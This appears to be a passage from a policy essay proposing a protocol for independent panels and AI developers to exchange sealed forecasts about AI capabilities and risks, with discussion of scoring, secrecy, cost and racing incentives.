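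It would also check whether people change their minds as they said they would. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median expert put the risk of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. AI had already done so by April 2025. Yet the forecasters in the Active Site study, whom the institute surveyed later that year, also gave a median of 0.3% for nearly the same event. Most were experts in biosecurity or virology, much like the earlier group, but they weren't necessarily the same people and may have expected stronger safeguards, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. It's still a reason not to rely on conditional forecasts until someone has asked the same people again.

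### A workable protocol

The following design combines the useful parts of these exercises. It needs a developer, an outside panel of perhaps 20 people and an organiser that works for neither.

1. **Ask identical questions.** The organiser writes about 15, each with a deadline, a rule for settling it and a statement of whether unreleased models count. Some should concern chips, power or sales, so that one surprising model can't decide every answer. For each conditional question, forecasters also say how likely the condition is and what they would think if it failed.
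2. **Seal the answers.** Both sides submit probabilities or ranges before seeing the other's. They also guess what the other side will say, which later helps to correct for shared information.
3. **List the data.** Beside each answer, forecasters name their main sources and the information date. The organiser can then see, for example, that both sides extended METR's trend.
4. **Share evidence, then forecasts.** Forecasters first see the other side's evidence and answer again. Only then do they see the other side's numbers and reasons, and answer a last time.
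5. **Publish the gaps.** The organiser reports where the two sides still differ and why, in words that both accept as fair.
6. **Score every round.** Once the outcomes are known, the organiser scores the sealed answers and the later ones, alongside a simple trend line.

Sealing the answers doesn't require much trust. Each side can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its answers, a code that can't be reversed but that anyone can recompute once the answers are released. The answers have to include a long random number, because otherwise a rival could try every percentage from 0 to 100 until the code matched.

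Here is an invented example for one question, whether AI will pass a certain month-long research test by the end of 2027.

| Stage | Developer | Panel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed answers | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| After clearing up what counts as a pass | 55% | 25% | 30 points |
| After the developer shows results from an unreleased model | 55% | 40% | 15 points |
| After both sides see each other's forecasts and reasons | 52% | 43% | 9 points |

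Ten points of the gap came from wording and 15 from private evidence. The last 6 are harder to interpret, since the panel may have found the developer's reasons convincing or simply deferred to it. The organiser therefore needs to keep the sealed answers, which are the right ones for measuring error correlation, even though the final answers are probably the better forecast.

With a big enough panel, the organiser could show the developer's private evidence to a randomly chosen half of the forecasters. If that half was more accurate than the other half over many questions, the evidence was useful. If their forecasts only moved closer to the developer's without becoming more accurate, the developer had persuaded them without informing them.

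The AI Office could require some of this information, but it would be an awkward organiser because it also investigates and fines the companies. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A separate research group could collect the answers and pass the results to the AI Office, which would need staff to read them. The Code's drafters complained in 2025 that following the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, and asked for a technical foresight unit.

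### Secrecy, cost and side effects

Developers will have a serious objection to publishing forecasts, which can reveal when their next big model is due. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that this concern applies even more to evidence, and a rival would learn much more from test results than from a probability based on them. The organiser can also reduce the risk by delaying publication. Economists could still test the Federal Reserve's forecasts after a five-year delay, although for AI a one-year delay would be more useful. Where the evidence has to stay secret, a few panellists could see it under a confidentiality agreement and report how much it changed their forecasts. Readers would have to trust those panellists, which is a drawback, but better than having to trust only the developer.

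Sarma and colleagues point out that a company may not want to share figures on how much AI automates its research on its own, because it fears competitors, regulators and bad publicity. They suggest industry commitments or agreements that governments help to arrange. Sealed answers suit such an agreement because every company can submit on the same day, so none has to go first.

The forecasts themselves would cost little. At LEAP's rate of $2,000 a year each, 20 panellists would cost $40,000. LEAP's superforecasters take about 90 minutes to answer five or six questions, so a round of 15 questions would take each panellist around four hours, and two rounds twice a year would take 16. Writing good questions and settling them would cost more. Access to private evidence would be the most expensive part. METR's examination of Anthropic took eleven weeks. A developer that won't pay for that could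 skip sharing evidence and still learn how far its forecasts are from the panel's, though not why.

The hardest objection is that forecasts change what people do. A warning may lead a company to add safeguards that prevent the harm, which makes the forecast look wrong. Asking forecasters separately about capabilities, harms and safeguards mostly solves this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study, the median expert put the epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies and DNA suppliers also took specified precautions. If those precautions were taken and no epidemic followed, it would be unfair to count that against the 1.25% forecast.

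Forecasts could also make companies race. A developer that learns its rivals expect to pass a threshold next year may hurry, or use their plans to excuse its own. Some safety frameworks already have "marginal-risk" clauses for cases where competitors release unsafe systems, and the AI Office told the taskforce in July that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Publishing individual companies' dates after a delay would reduce this danger but not remove it. But executives already announce early dates in interviews, without probabilities or outside forecasts for comparison. A rival that now hears only "two to three years" might have less reason to hurry if it also saw that the company's own sealed forecast put the probability at 30%.
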